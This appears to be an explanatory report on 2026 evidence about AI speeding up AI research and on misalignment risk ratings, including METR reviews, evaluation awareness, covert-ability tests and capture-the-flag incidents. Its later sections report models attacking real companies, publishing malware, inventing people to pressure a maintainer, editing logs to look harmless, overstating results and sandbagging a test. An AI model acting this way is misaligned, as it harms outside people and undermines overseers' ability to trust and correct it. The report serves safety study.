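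When participants hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most, the measured effect can be much smaller than the real one. For example, a programmer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save half an hour on each of six tasks and five hours on each of the other four. If the programmer submits only the first six, the measured saving is 5 percent, although AI would save 23 percent of the time across all ten. One participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would have taken the participant 20.

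METR therefore regards its new estimates as a probable lower limit. A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this. It estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If AI helps most where people expect it to, the missing tasks would have raised the average.

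METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher who builds an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days has worked much faster, but the chart may have added little to the project.

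METR asked about value in several ways, and the answers were moderately consistent. Their consistency could not show that they were accurate, because someone who overestimates AI's help will probably do so in every version of the question. Seven people reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

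### Anthropic's evidence in February

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low" because it judged, from five kinds of evidence, that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research.

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near saturation on most tasks |
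| Second internal set of AI research tasks | 0.613, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the level of an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months |
| Pace of improvement across models | Roughly steady, with low confidence |

The internal tests could no longer show that the model was too weak, because it had saturated most of the first set and passed the limit on the second. Scores on SWE-bench Verified could still rise, but the benchmark's faulty scripts rejected some correct solutions, and fixing well-defined software problems is only part of research. The finding therefore rested mainly on the survey.

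The staff also gave reasons, which are more informative about the model than the vote count. They reported that the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and had too little information about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent. The programmers in METR's trial had got this kind of estimate wrong.

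### METR's review of the survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) agrees that the risk was very low but concludes that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish this.

The most important question in the survey was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1 percent had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45 percent. If all 16 people had privately believed the chance was 40 percent, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, but few readers would call a 40 percent chance very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write any percentage.

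Five of the 16 had first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question again, but METR found that the February report had counted the missing answer as a "no". Correctly counted, 15 people put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

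METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. The follow-up could still bias the result, because it could correct mistakes in only one direction. For example, two of the eleven who answered "unlikely" may have been thinking of a harder threshold than the one Anthropic meant, but nobody asked them.

The survey's wording also favoured ruling the danger out. Its introduction described it as one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording, the follow-up and the small sample minor problems. It was more concerned about the coarse answers and about whether staff could judge AI's effect on their work at all, given the 2025 trial.

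METR also found two gaps in Anthropic's argument, neither of which a better survey would have closed. Anthropic had used AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, such as weapons development, without arguing that AI research would be automated first. It had also considered only full automation. Progress could still become dangerously fast if AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people chose the direction. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to full automation, but because of these gaps it was uncertain whether this was enough to make the risk low.

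METR accepted the "very low" rating because of outside evidence. It had run its own tests on the model, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Unpublished material from Anthropic also helped, but METR said it would still have needed the outside evidence.

### A correct conclusion and a supported one

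Even a correct conclusion is supported only if the evidence would probably have looked different had the conclusion been false. Anthropic's rating may therefore have been correct in February without being well supported, just as genes were made of DNA even while Avery's critics had a good objection to his evidence.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. An assessor starts with a 10 percent probability that Opus 4.6 can automate research in an important field. Given the coarse answers and the follow-up, the survey might have had a 50 percent chance of producing its reassuring result if the model was capable, and a 95 percent chance if it was not. The survey then lowers the probability only to about 5.5 percent. Months of public use are more informative. If a capable model had only a 20 percent chance of going unreported for that long, the absence of reports alone would lower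 the probability from 10 to about 2 percent.

The two kinds of evidence complement each other. A company that had quietly automated its own research might not tell the public, but its staff would know. An outsider might find a use for the model that no one at Anthropic had tried. But some of the outside evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so that part could not have supported the release decision.

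An unsupported conclusion is most dangerous when it is applied to the next model. The same survey could have reassured Anthropic about a much more capable model, as long as no respondent put the chance at 50 percent or more. METR's agreement doesn't extend to later models either, because its review covers only Opus 4.6 and weaker models and explicitly excludes the later Claude Mythos Preview.

The review was also not fully independent. METR relied partly on material that Anthropic had chosen to share, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. METR's own tests and the public record were less affected by this problem.

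### Estimates of the pace since February

In August Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", less confidently than before, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The post describes the rating as unchanged, but the overall rating in February was "very low". Anthropic also used "low" in its February explanation, so the wording alone doesn't show whether it thought the risk had grown.

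The August report included a new test called CoBench, which, as Mowshowitz explains, measures how often a model can find the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. An unreleased model, "Model 2", scored 62.8 percent, and Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, so the score probably understates the share of such problems that Model 2 could solve. If the removed problems made up half of the original set and Model 2 could solve them all, it would solve about 81 percent of the full set.

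Anthropic also uses a warning threshold based on speed, which a model reaches when AI automation doubles the pace of AI progress. In August the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems.

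The amount of code is a poor measure of research. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies more than twice as much output per researcher, if a line of code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. For instance, if AI needs twice as many lines for the same job, eight times as much code means only four times as much work done.

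In September Anthropic published another measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* puts this share at 26 percent in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The February figure fits the view that Opus 4.6 was far from replacing researchers, and the August figure shows how quickly that view could become outdated. But Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind both figures, so the figures would be too high if the models overrated their contribution.

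Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster research gets done. If the 26 percent had previously taken up 26 percent of researchers' time and now took none, the researchers could finish the same total about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The gain would be smaller if people spent time supervising Claude, or if Claude mostly led projects that nobody would otherwise have done.

METR's November estimate, that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before, relates more directly to the company's threshold. The baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7-fold for AI's own contribution would put Anthropic just below the threshold, but the same calculation gives about 1.2 to 2.4 across METR's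 range of 1.3 to 3 times, so Anthropic may already have crossed it.

### Giving AI a whole research project

Two other studies tested whether AI could do research from start to finish. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, internet access and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

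Both were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas much like those of the human authors. But they tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented inconclusive negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Repeating one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different surrounding software produced nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the first setup probably doesn't explain them.

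The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The AI reviewers had no approach of their own to prefer, and they also never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. They raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, which supports those objections. But the rejections are weak evidence unless the AI reviewers accept good papers, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

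Anonymous peer review avoids the graders' bias, but its decisions can be inconsistent. In experiments by the NeurIPS conference, two committees reviewed the same papers and reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes. If each paper had an independent 10 percent chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

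Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) measured the results of AI agents' research instead of relying on a reviewer's opinion. The agents had to invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. The agents also overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a reason for caution about any measure that relies on AI models to rate AI work.

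AI does much better when it has a fixed score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat human experts at such tasks. In August Anthropic reported a project in which Claude, working by itself, trained models to score better on public benchmarks that test for faults such as deception. These successes don't contradict the two failures, because open-ended research also requires deciding what to measure and when to abandon an approach.

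### Which results measure the same thing

| Evidence | What it measures | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| METR's productivity experiments | Time per programming task | Programmers hold back the tasks where AI helps most |
| METR's survey | Value of people's work, in their own opinion | People tend to overestimate AI's help |
| Anthropic's code count | Amount of code | AI may write longer code or less important code |
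| Share of research led by Claude | Who leads the work | Anthropic's models do the rating |
| METR's November estimate | Pace of AI progress at one company | Its range is wide, and AI is only one cause of the change |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Whether AI alone can write a publishable paper | There were two questions, and the graders knew that AI wrote the papers |
| Owen and Bye | Whether AI alone can invent a good training method | They compared the agents with only one human method |

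The last two studies come closest to measuring the same thing, which is whether AI can take an open research question to a worthwhile new result without human direction. Their main weaknesses differ, since a grader's preference for a familiar approach can't affect a measured gain in performance. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that mid-2026 AI models struggled with such work. But this evidence covers only three research problems, and both studies used GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents with much larger budgets or better software might have done better in both.

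Several of the other results are close to a doubling. Anthropic's staff reported a median productivity gain of 100 percent, respondents to one of METR's survey questions reported a twofold gain in value, Kwa calculated more than twice the output per researcher, and METR later estimated a doubling in the pace of progress. The first two are people's opinions of their own work and could share the error that the 2025 trial exposed. Kwa's figure comes from counting code, and METR's later estimate describes a whole company.

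Doubling what each researcher gets done doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power. In a simple model where the pace is proportional to the square root of research effort multiplied by computing power, doubling the effort with the same computers gives only 1.41 times the pace. A company could also double its pace without any help from AI if it bought enough computers. An assessor who treated the four figures as four confirmations of the same doubling would be mixing up different quantities.

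Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from METR's latest tests of public models that abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly while tests are becoming less able to measure them. The two failed attempts at independent research are less reassuring about Anthropic's threshold than they seem, because an AI that can't choose a good research question could still double the pace of progress by doing the engineering for people who can.

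## Anthropic's misalignment ratings and the 2026 testing incidents

A model that does much of a company's engineering could also do damage that nobody asked for. Anthropic calls this danger the risk from misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against the intentions of the people it works for. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk "very low" for the company's models of summer 2025, and Anthropic still used those words in April 2026. It raised the rating in August. By then, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had disclosed that models had attacked real companies and people during security tests.

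### How Anthropic reached "very low" in April

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only staff and selected customers could use. It considers what would happen if the model misused its access inside an organisation in a way that made a later disaster much more likely. Anthropic gives the example of increasing the probability of a global catastrophe by half or more. It examined six routes to such an outcome, including sabotage of safety research, hidden weaknesses in code, and the model copying itself out of the company's control.

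On any of these routes, the model has to attempt something harmful and the attempt has to succeed. Anthropic assessed these two steps separately, so the overall rating is a chain. To judge whether the model would attempt harm, the company used five kinds of evidence from sources it called "often independent":

- behavioural audits, in which investigators put the model in invented situations and look for misconduct
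- pilot use, in which staff gave the model real work and monitored what it did
- checks on training, both of the tasks and of the model's behaviour while it learnt
- experience with earlier models
- tests of covert ability, meaning how well the model can do something harmful without anyone noticing

The audits found no hidden goals, and on nearly every measure Mythos Preview was the best-behaved model Anthropic had released. But earlier versions had sometimes taken reckless actions to finish a difficult task, and very rarely had tried to hide them. Anthropic found the most worrying behaviour in the early pilot through staff use, not through its tests.

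In SHADE-Arena, a test of covert ability, a model has to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. When Mythos Preview reasoned at length, it succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time, while earlier models had almost never succeeded. In another test, none of the recent models could reliably keep a password secret through a long conversation. Anthropic considered this moderately strong evidence that Mythos Preview couldn't carry out complex covert tasks reliably.

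A clean audit could mean that the model has no dangerous tendencies, that it hid them, or that the tests failed to bring them out. Anthropic thought the model was unlikely to have hidden anything because the model did badly on the tests of its ability to act covertly. Anthropic thought the tests were unlikely to have missed anything important because staff had also used the model for real work that offered opportunities for harm. It therefore had "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of the six routes.

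Anthropic then listed 21 mitigating factors that could stop an attempt across the six routes, and rated 11 "moderate" and 10 "weak". The final risk rating, "very low, but higher than for previous models", therefore depends on how much protection these factors give together. Although the model behaved better than previous ones, the risk was higher because staff trusted a more capable model with more important work and checked on it less often.

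### A premise behind most of the evidence

Much of this evidence depends on the premise that current models can't hide misconduct well.

| Evidence | Dependence on the premise |
|---|---|
| Behavioural audits | Heavy: a model that recognised the tests and could keep a secret would pass |
| Pilot use | Partial: there is no test to recognise, but a model could still hide misconduct from staff and monitors |
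| Records of behaviour in training | Heavy: Anthropic expected the worst kinds of misalignment to leave visible signs |
| Design of the training tasks | Slight: the check concerns what the tasks reward, not how the model behaves |
| Experience with earlier models | Heavy: a lack of warning signs is reassuring only if those models would have given some |
| Tests of covert ability | These are the main evidence for the premise, but they assume that the model did its best |

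Even the check on the training tasks relied partly on the model. An early version of Mythos Preview scored each task out of 100 for whether it might encourage a model to seek power. No task scored above 18, and staff reviewed every task that scored above 5.

The tests of covert ability involve some circular reasoning. A model with hidden goals might fail them deliberately so that people would trust the monitors. Anthropic considered this unlikely, partly because failing plausibly without revealing the plan would take considerable skill, and the same tests suggested that Mythos Preview lacked it. Two results leave some doubt. Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.6 on two covert tests, which Anthropic found surprising, and in a test of research ability it once chose a lower-scoring answer to look less suspicious.

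Anthropic also tested its audits by training models to misbehave and checking whether the audits detected it. The audits succeeded in the first three exercises and failed in the fourth, although the company's monitors caught the fourth model. These exercises measure how often an audit misses a misaligned model, a figure needed to calculate the likelihood ratio of a clean audit.

The premise also affects both steps of the chain, since a model that can hide its intentions from an audit can probably hide its actions from a monitor. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the model can hide misconduct well. If it can't, there is a 1 percent chance that it will attempt harm and a 5 percent chance that monitoring will miss the attempt. If it can, these chances are 10 and 50 percent. (These numbers are invented.) The overall risk is

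0.95 × 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.3 percent.

An assessor who multiplied the averages for each step would get only 0.1 percent. About five sixths of the true figure comes from the unlikely case in which the model can hide misconduct well.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) raises the same issue about methods for making models safe. Developers increasingly rely on several imperfect methods at once, which works well only if the methods don't tend to fail together.

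### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is the best-known way for a set of audits to fail together. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that a model that can deceive people and recognise tests could look harmless in an evaluation and behave differently once in use. The audits would share this flaw, so running more of them would soon stop adding confidence.

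Alignment tests are especially vulnerable to this flaw. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that they have to show what a model will do when it has the opportunity, rather than what it can do, as capability tests must. AISI describes alignment tests as still "nascent".

Recent models often consider that they might be in a test. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 percent of cases in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have behaved differently in those cases. But at the same rate, only about 40 of 1,000 scenarios would show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Even if it behaved perfectly in all 40, the true rate of misconduct could be as high as 7 percent. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its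 written reasoning.

In April, Anthropic relied mainly on two answers to this problem. The first was pilot use, in which the model does real work and there is no invented scenario for it to recognise as a test. The second was to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour got worse. Mythos Preview became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little. This is better evidence than another ordinary audit because it directly addresses the model's ability to recognise tests. However, Anthropic had not shown that the technique would expose a misaligned model, and had not used it in its most realistic tests.

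### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 rating

METR had questioned the audits before the April report. In March 2026 it completed its review of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. In that report, Anthropic argued, among other things, that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible".

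METR's main disagreement was about how well the alignment assessment could detect misconduct. Evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and METR knew of some minor misconduct that the assessment had missed and suspected there was more. It recommended deeper investigations of evaluation awareness and of reasoning that a model might conceal.

METR said it was more confident in the rating because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR relied on similar evidence two months later, when it reviewed Anthropic's rating for automated research. Public use complements an audit well because ordinary users aren't staging a test, but it can reveal only problems that somebody notices. If a dangerous model had a 30 percent chance of causing a visible incident in those weeks, and a safe model had none, the lack of incidents would favour "safe" by only 1 /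 0.7, or about 1.4 to 1.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The incidents took place in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, then found a fourth in August and described it in September. AISI disclosed its own on 4 August. The table combines figures from AISI's *Incident Report* and a later assessment by Anthropic.

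| | Anthropic's exercises | AISI's exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake, although the instructions said there was none | Open on purpose |
| Usual safeguards against hacking | Off | Off |
| Runs with unauthorised actions | 7 runs, in four incidents | 10 of 122 runs |
| Models involved | Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model | Mythos 5 (9 of its 43 runs) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (1 of its 35 runs) |

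In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 published malware in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password or key, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target, copied its users' data and deleted records. The internal research model broke into an outside system but stopped when it recognised that the company was real. The early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after its exercise became impossible and its attempt to quit failed.

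In the worst case AISI reported, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that the incident caused real-world harm. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in total, but most belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. One agent also left public messages and materials that later agents found and used. An assessor therefore can't treat the ten runs as independent observations or as a random sample of how often a model misbehaves.

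In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules, which may have encouraged it to look for a solution elsewhere. But agents also attacked outsiders in runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution. In July, AISI had described an earlier case in which a model facing an accidentally impossible exercise ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, though this caused no damage.

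After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity. An initial scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleading rate, because in most of those runs the model had no opportunity to attack anyone. It would be more useful to divide by the number of runs in which a model could reach the internet and had a reason to leave the exercise, but Anthropic doesn't give that number.

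In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real company's system. This happened before Anthropic rated Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but nobody knew about it in April, when Anthropic counted the lack of warning signs from earlier models as evidence. Knowing about it wouldn't have overturned the April argument, which was mainly about hidden goals, because the attack showed no sign of those. But the record of earlier models was less complete than Anthropic thought.

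### What the incidents changed

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the August report treats misalignment more formally than its other two subjects, automated research and biological weapons. A more formal calculation still depends on how well the tests detect misconduct.

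The incidents did not refute the April rating. The rating concerned actions that could greatly increase the chance of a catastrophe, and nothing in the incidents came close to that. The April report was also about Mythos Preview, which was not one of the models involved. In its own four incidents, Anthropic found no hidden goals, no coordination between agents and no attempts to avoid oversight. AISI's case was more troubling because the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when somebody challenged it, though it too was trying to finish the exercise.

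The incidents refuted the assumption that pre-release audits would reveal misconduct of this severity. In September Anthropic wrote that its auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had never tested Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and couldn't be solved within its limits. The tests therefore didn't bring out the behaviour, which is the third of the three possibilities a clean audit leaves, and Mythos 5 didn't need to hide anything from the auditors.

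Pilot use had a different weakness from the audits but also failed to reveal the behaviour, because ordinary engineering work seldom resembles an impossible hacking exercise. Two sources of evidence can therefore have different biases and still fail to cover the same situations.

Assessors can reasonably raise a rating without a catastrophe if they learn that their tests are less sensitive than they thought. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of new models are dangerously reckless and that safe models always pass an audit. If reckless models pass 10 percent of the time, a pass lowers the probability that a model is reckless to about 1 percent. If they pass half the time, a pass lowers it only to about 5 percent.

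Monitoring was also less reliable than it had seemed. When Anthropic tested its safeguards on records of the incidents, newer monitors that can block actions reliably caught the behaviour. But one of the monitors that review activity afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. If the audit and a monitor would both miss the same incident, that is a reason to doubt any calculation that multiplies their failure rates.

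Readers' prior expectations also affect how much the August disclosures should worry them. Mowshowitz found the report moderately reassuring overall, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected Anthropic to disclose them all.

### Whether the models believed they were in a simulation

On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. In September the company withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Both a model that sincerely thought it was in a simulation and a model looking for an excuse to continue would write such a statement, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

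Anthropic then investigated the first three incidents in depth with several methods. The results below are for Mythos 5.

| Method | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the model's written reasoning | It described the evidence as simulated at 72% of its actions and clearly as real at about 1% | Models don't write down everything that influences them |
| Showing each piece of evidence to separate copies of the model | The copies judged 79% of it to be real | The copies lacked the context of the exercise |
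| Asking questions partway through | It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers described as private, and 13% otherwise | The wording of a question affects the answer |
| Re-running the model with altered evidence | Signs that the target was real changed what it wrote, but not clearly what it did | An edited record can't fully reproduce the original situation |
| Analysing activity inside the model | A signal that the setting was real appeared in 19% of the actions where the model called it simulated | One tool can invent explanations, and the other gives only scores for single words |

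The difference between 1 and 79 percent suggests biased reasoning, though bias may not explain all of it. The model's original instructions said it had no internet access, which gave it a reason to interpret the evidence differently from copies that saw only the evidence. The change in its answers over time is harder to explain this way. Just after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious software, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88 percent of its answers. This fell to about 15 percent and later to almost zero, even as the evidence that the internet was real kept growing.

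The re-runs test most directly whether the model's stated belief explains what it did. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding signs of a real target raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. Yet it acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of runs both with and without those signs. If it had acted mainly because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have changed its behavior more.

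The belief still affected what the model did. When a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the software by its original route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. It apparently needed to be nearly certain that it would harm real systems before it stopped, which supports Anthropic's description of its behaviour as reckless.

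Whether the model stopped also depended on what it had just been doing. A reminder to stay within the exercise made it stop 90 percent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier.

For Opus 4.7, by contrast, the re-runs supported the model's account, which was that its target was a real company but the exercise permitted the attack. Adding a record that confirmed the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it (69 percent without the record, 67 percent with it). A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 percent, and a stronger instruction from the user cut it to zero. The model's belief about permission therefore guided its actions, but it had hardly checked whether the belief was true. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, Opus 4.7 always conceded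 that its actions were not permitted.

In the original record, the internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic replayed up to ten further actions from that point, the model stopped only 5.5 percent of the time. An assessor who read only the original record might have concluded that the model could be trusted to stop.

These methods meet the main requirement for triangulation, because their likely errors differ. Written reasoning and answers to questions are reliable only if they describe the model's motives accurately, while re-runs and analysis of internal activity don't depend on such descriptions. The methods also share some weaknesses, since all the results for Mythos 5 start from one long record, and Anthropic used AI models to classify most of the outputs and couldn't check every one. A miscalibrated classifier would affect the absolute percentages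 more than a comparison between two conditions, so the comparisons in the re-runs are stronger evidence than the percentages. The analysis of internal activity is weaker evidence, and Anthropic considers it inconclusive on its own.

Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The company gave METR wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation of all four incidents.

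### AISI's investigation

AISI investigated its own incident separately. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated copies of the original exercise, examined their reasoning and asked them about the limits of the task. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

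AISI (2026) replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not lower the rate of attacks. This agrees with Anthropic's re-runs, in which signs of a real target also made little difference. The agreement is useful because a different team studied a different incident. But both teams tested Mythos 5 in artificial versions of the original incidents, so their results could share an error if the model behaves differently in such versions.

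Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, but the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, evaluators could dismiss the most worrying results because of the model's own explanation.

On the same day in October, Anthropic published its own analysis of the nine Mythos 5 runs, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", a much harsher judgement than its first explanation of its own incidents in July.

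### Newer models and the November rating

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the hacking exercise to compare models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test, because the auditing system tried to provoke misconduct.

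XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behave better. The cause could be improved training or greater awareness of being tested. There is direct evidence that training helps. Anthropic gave a partly trained version of Mythos 5 more tasks that reward a model for respecting limits. That version averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The company had left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now thinks this was a mistake.

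Awareness of being tested could still explain part of the improvement. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested. This awareness can bias results in either direction, because a model may attack more readily if it thinks the people involved aren't real, as Mythos 5 seems to have done, or behave better than it would in real use if it thinks it is being judged. An assessor therefore needs to know both how often a model is suspicious and what it concludes from its suspicion. Suppressing the suspicion inside a newer model and rerunning the exercise would help show how much of the improvement comes from training.

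In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as "low", according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. When tested in a deliberately weakened practice environment, the model used passwords or files from outside that environment in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. But Opus 5.5 did almost as well, so if it was also less suspicious than Mythos 5.2 in these particular tests, suspicion is unlikely to explain the whole improvement since Mythos 5.
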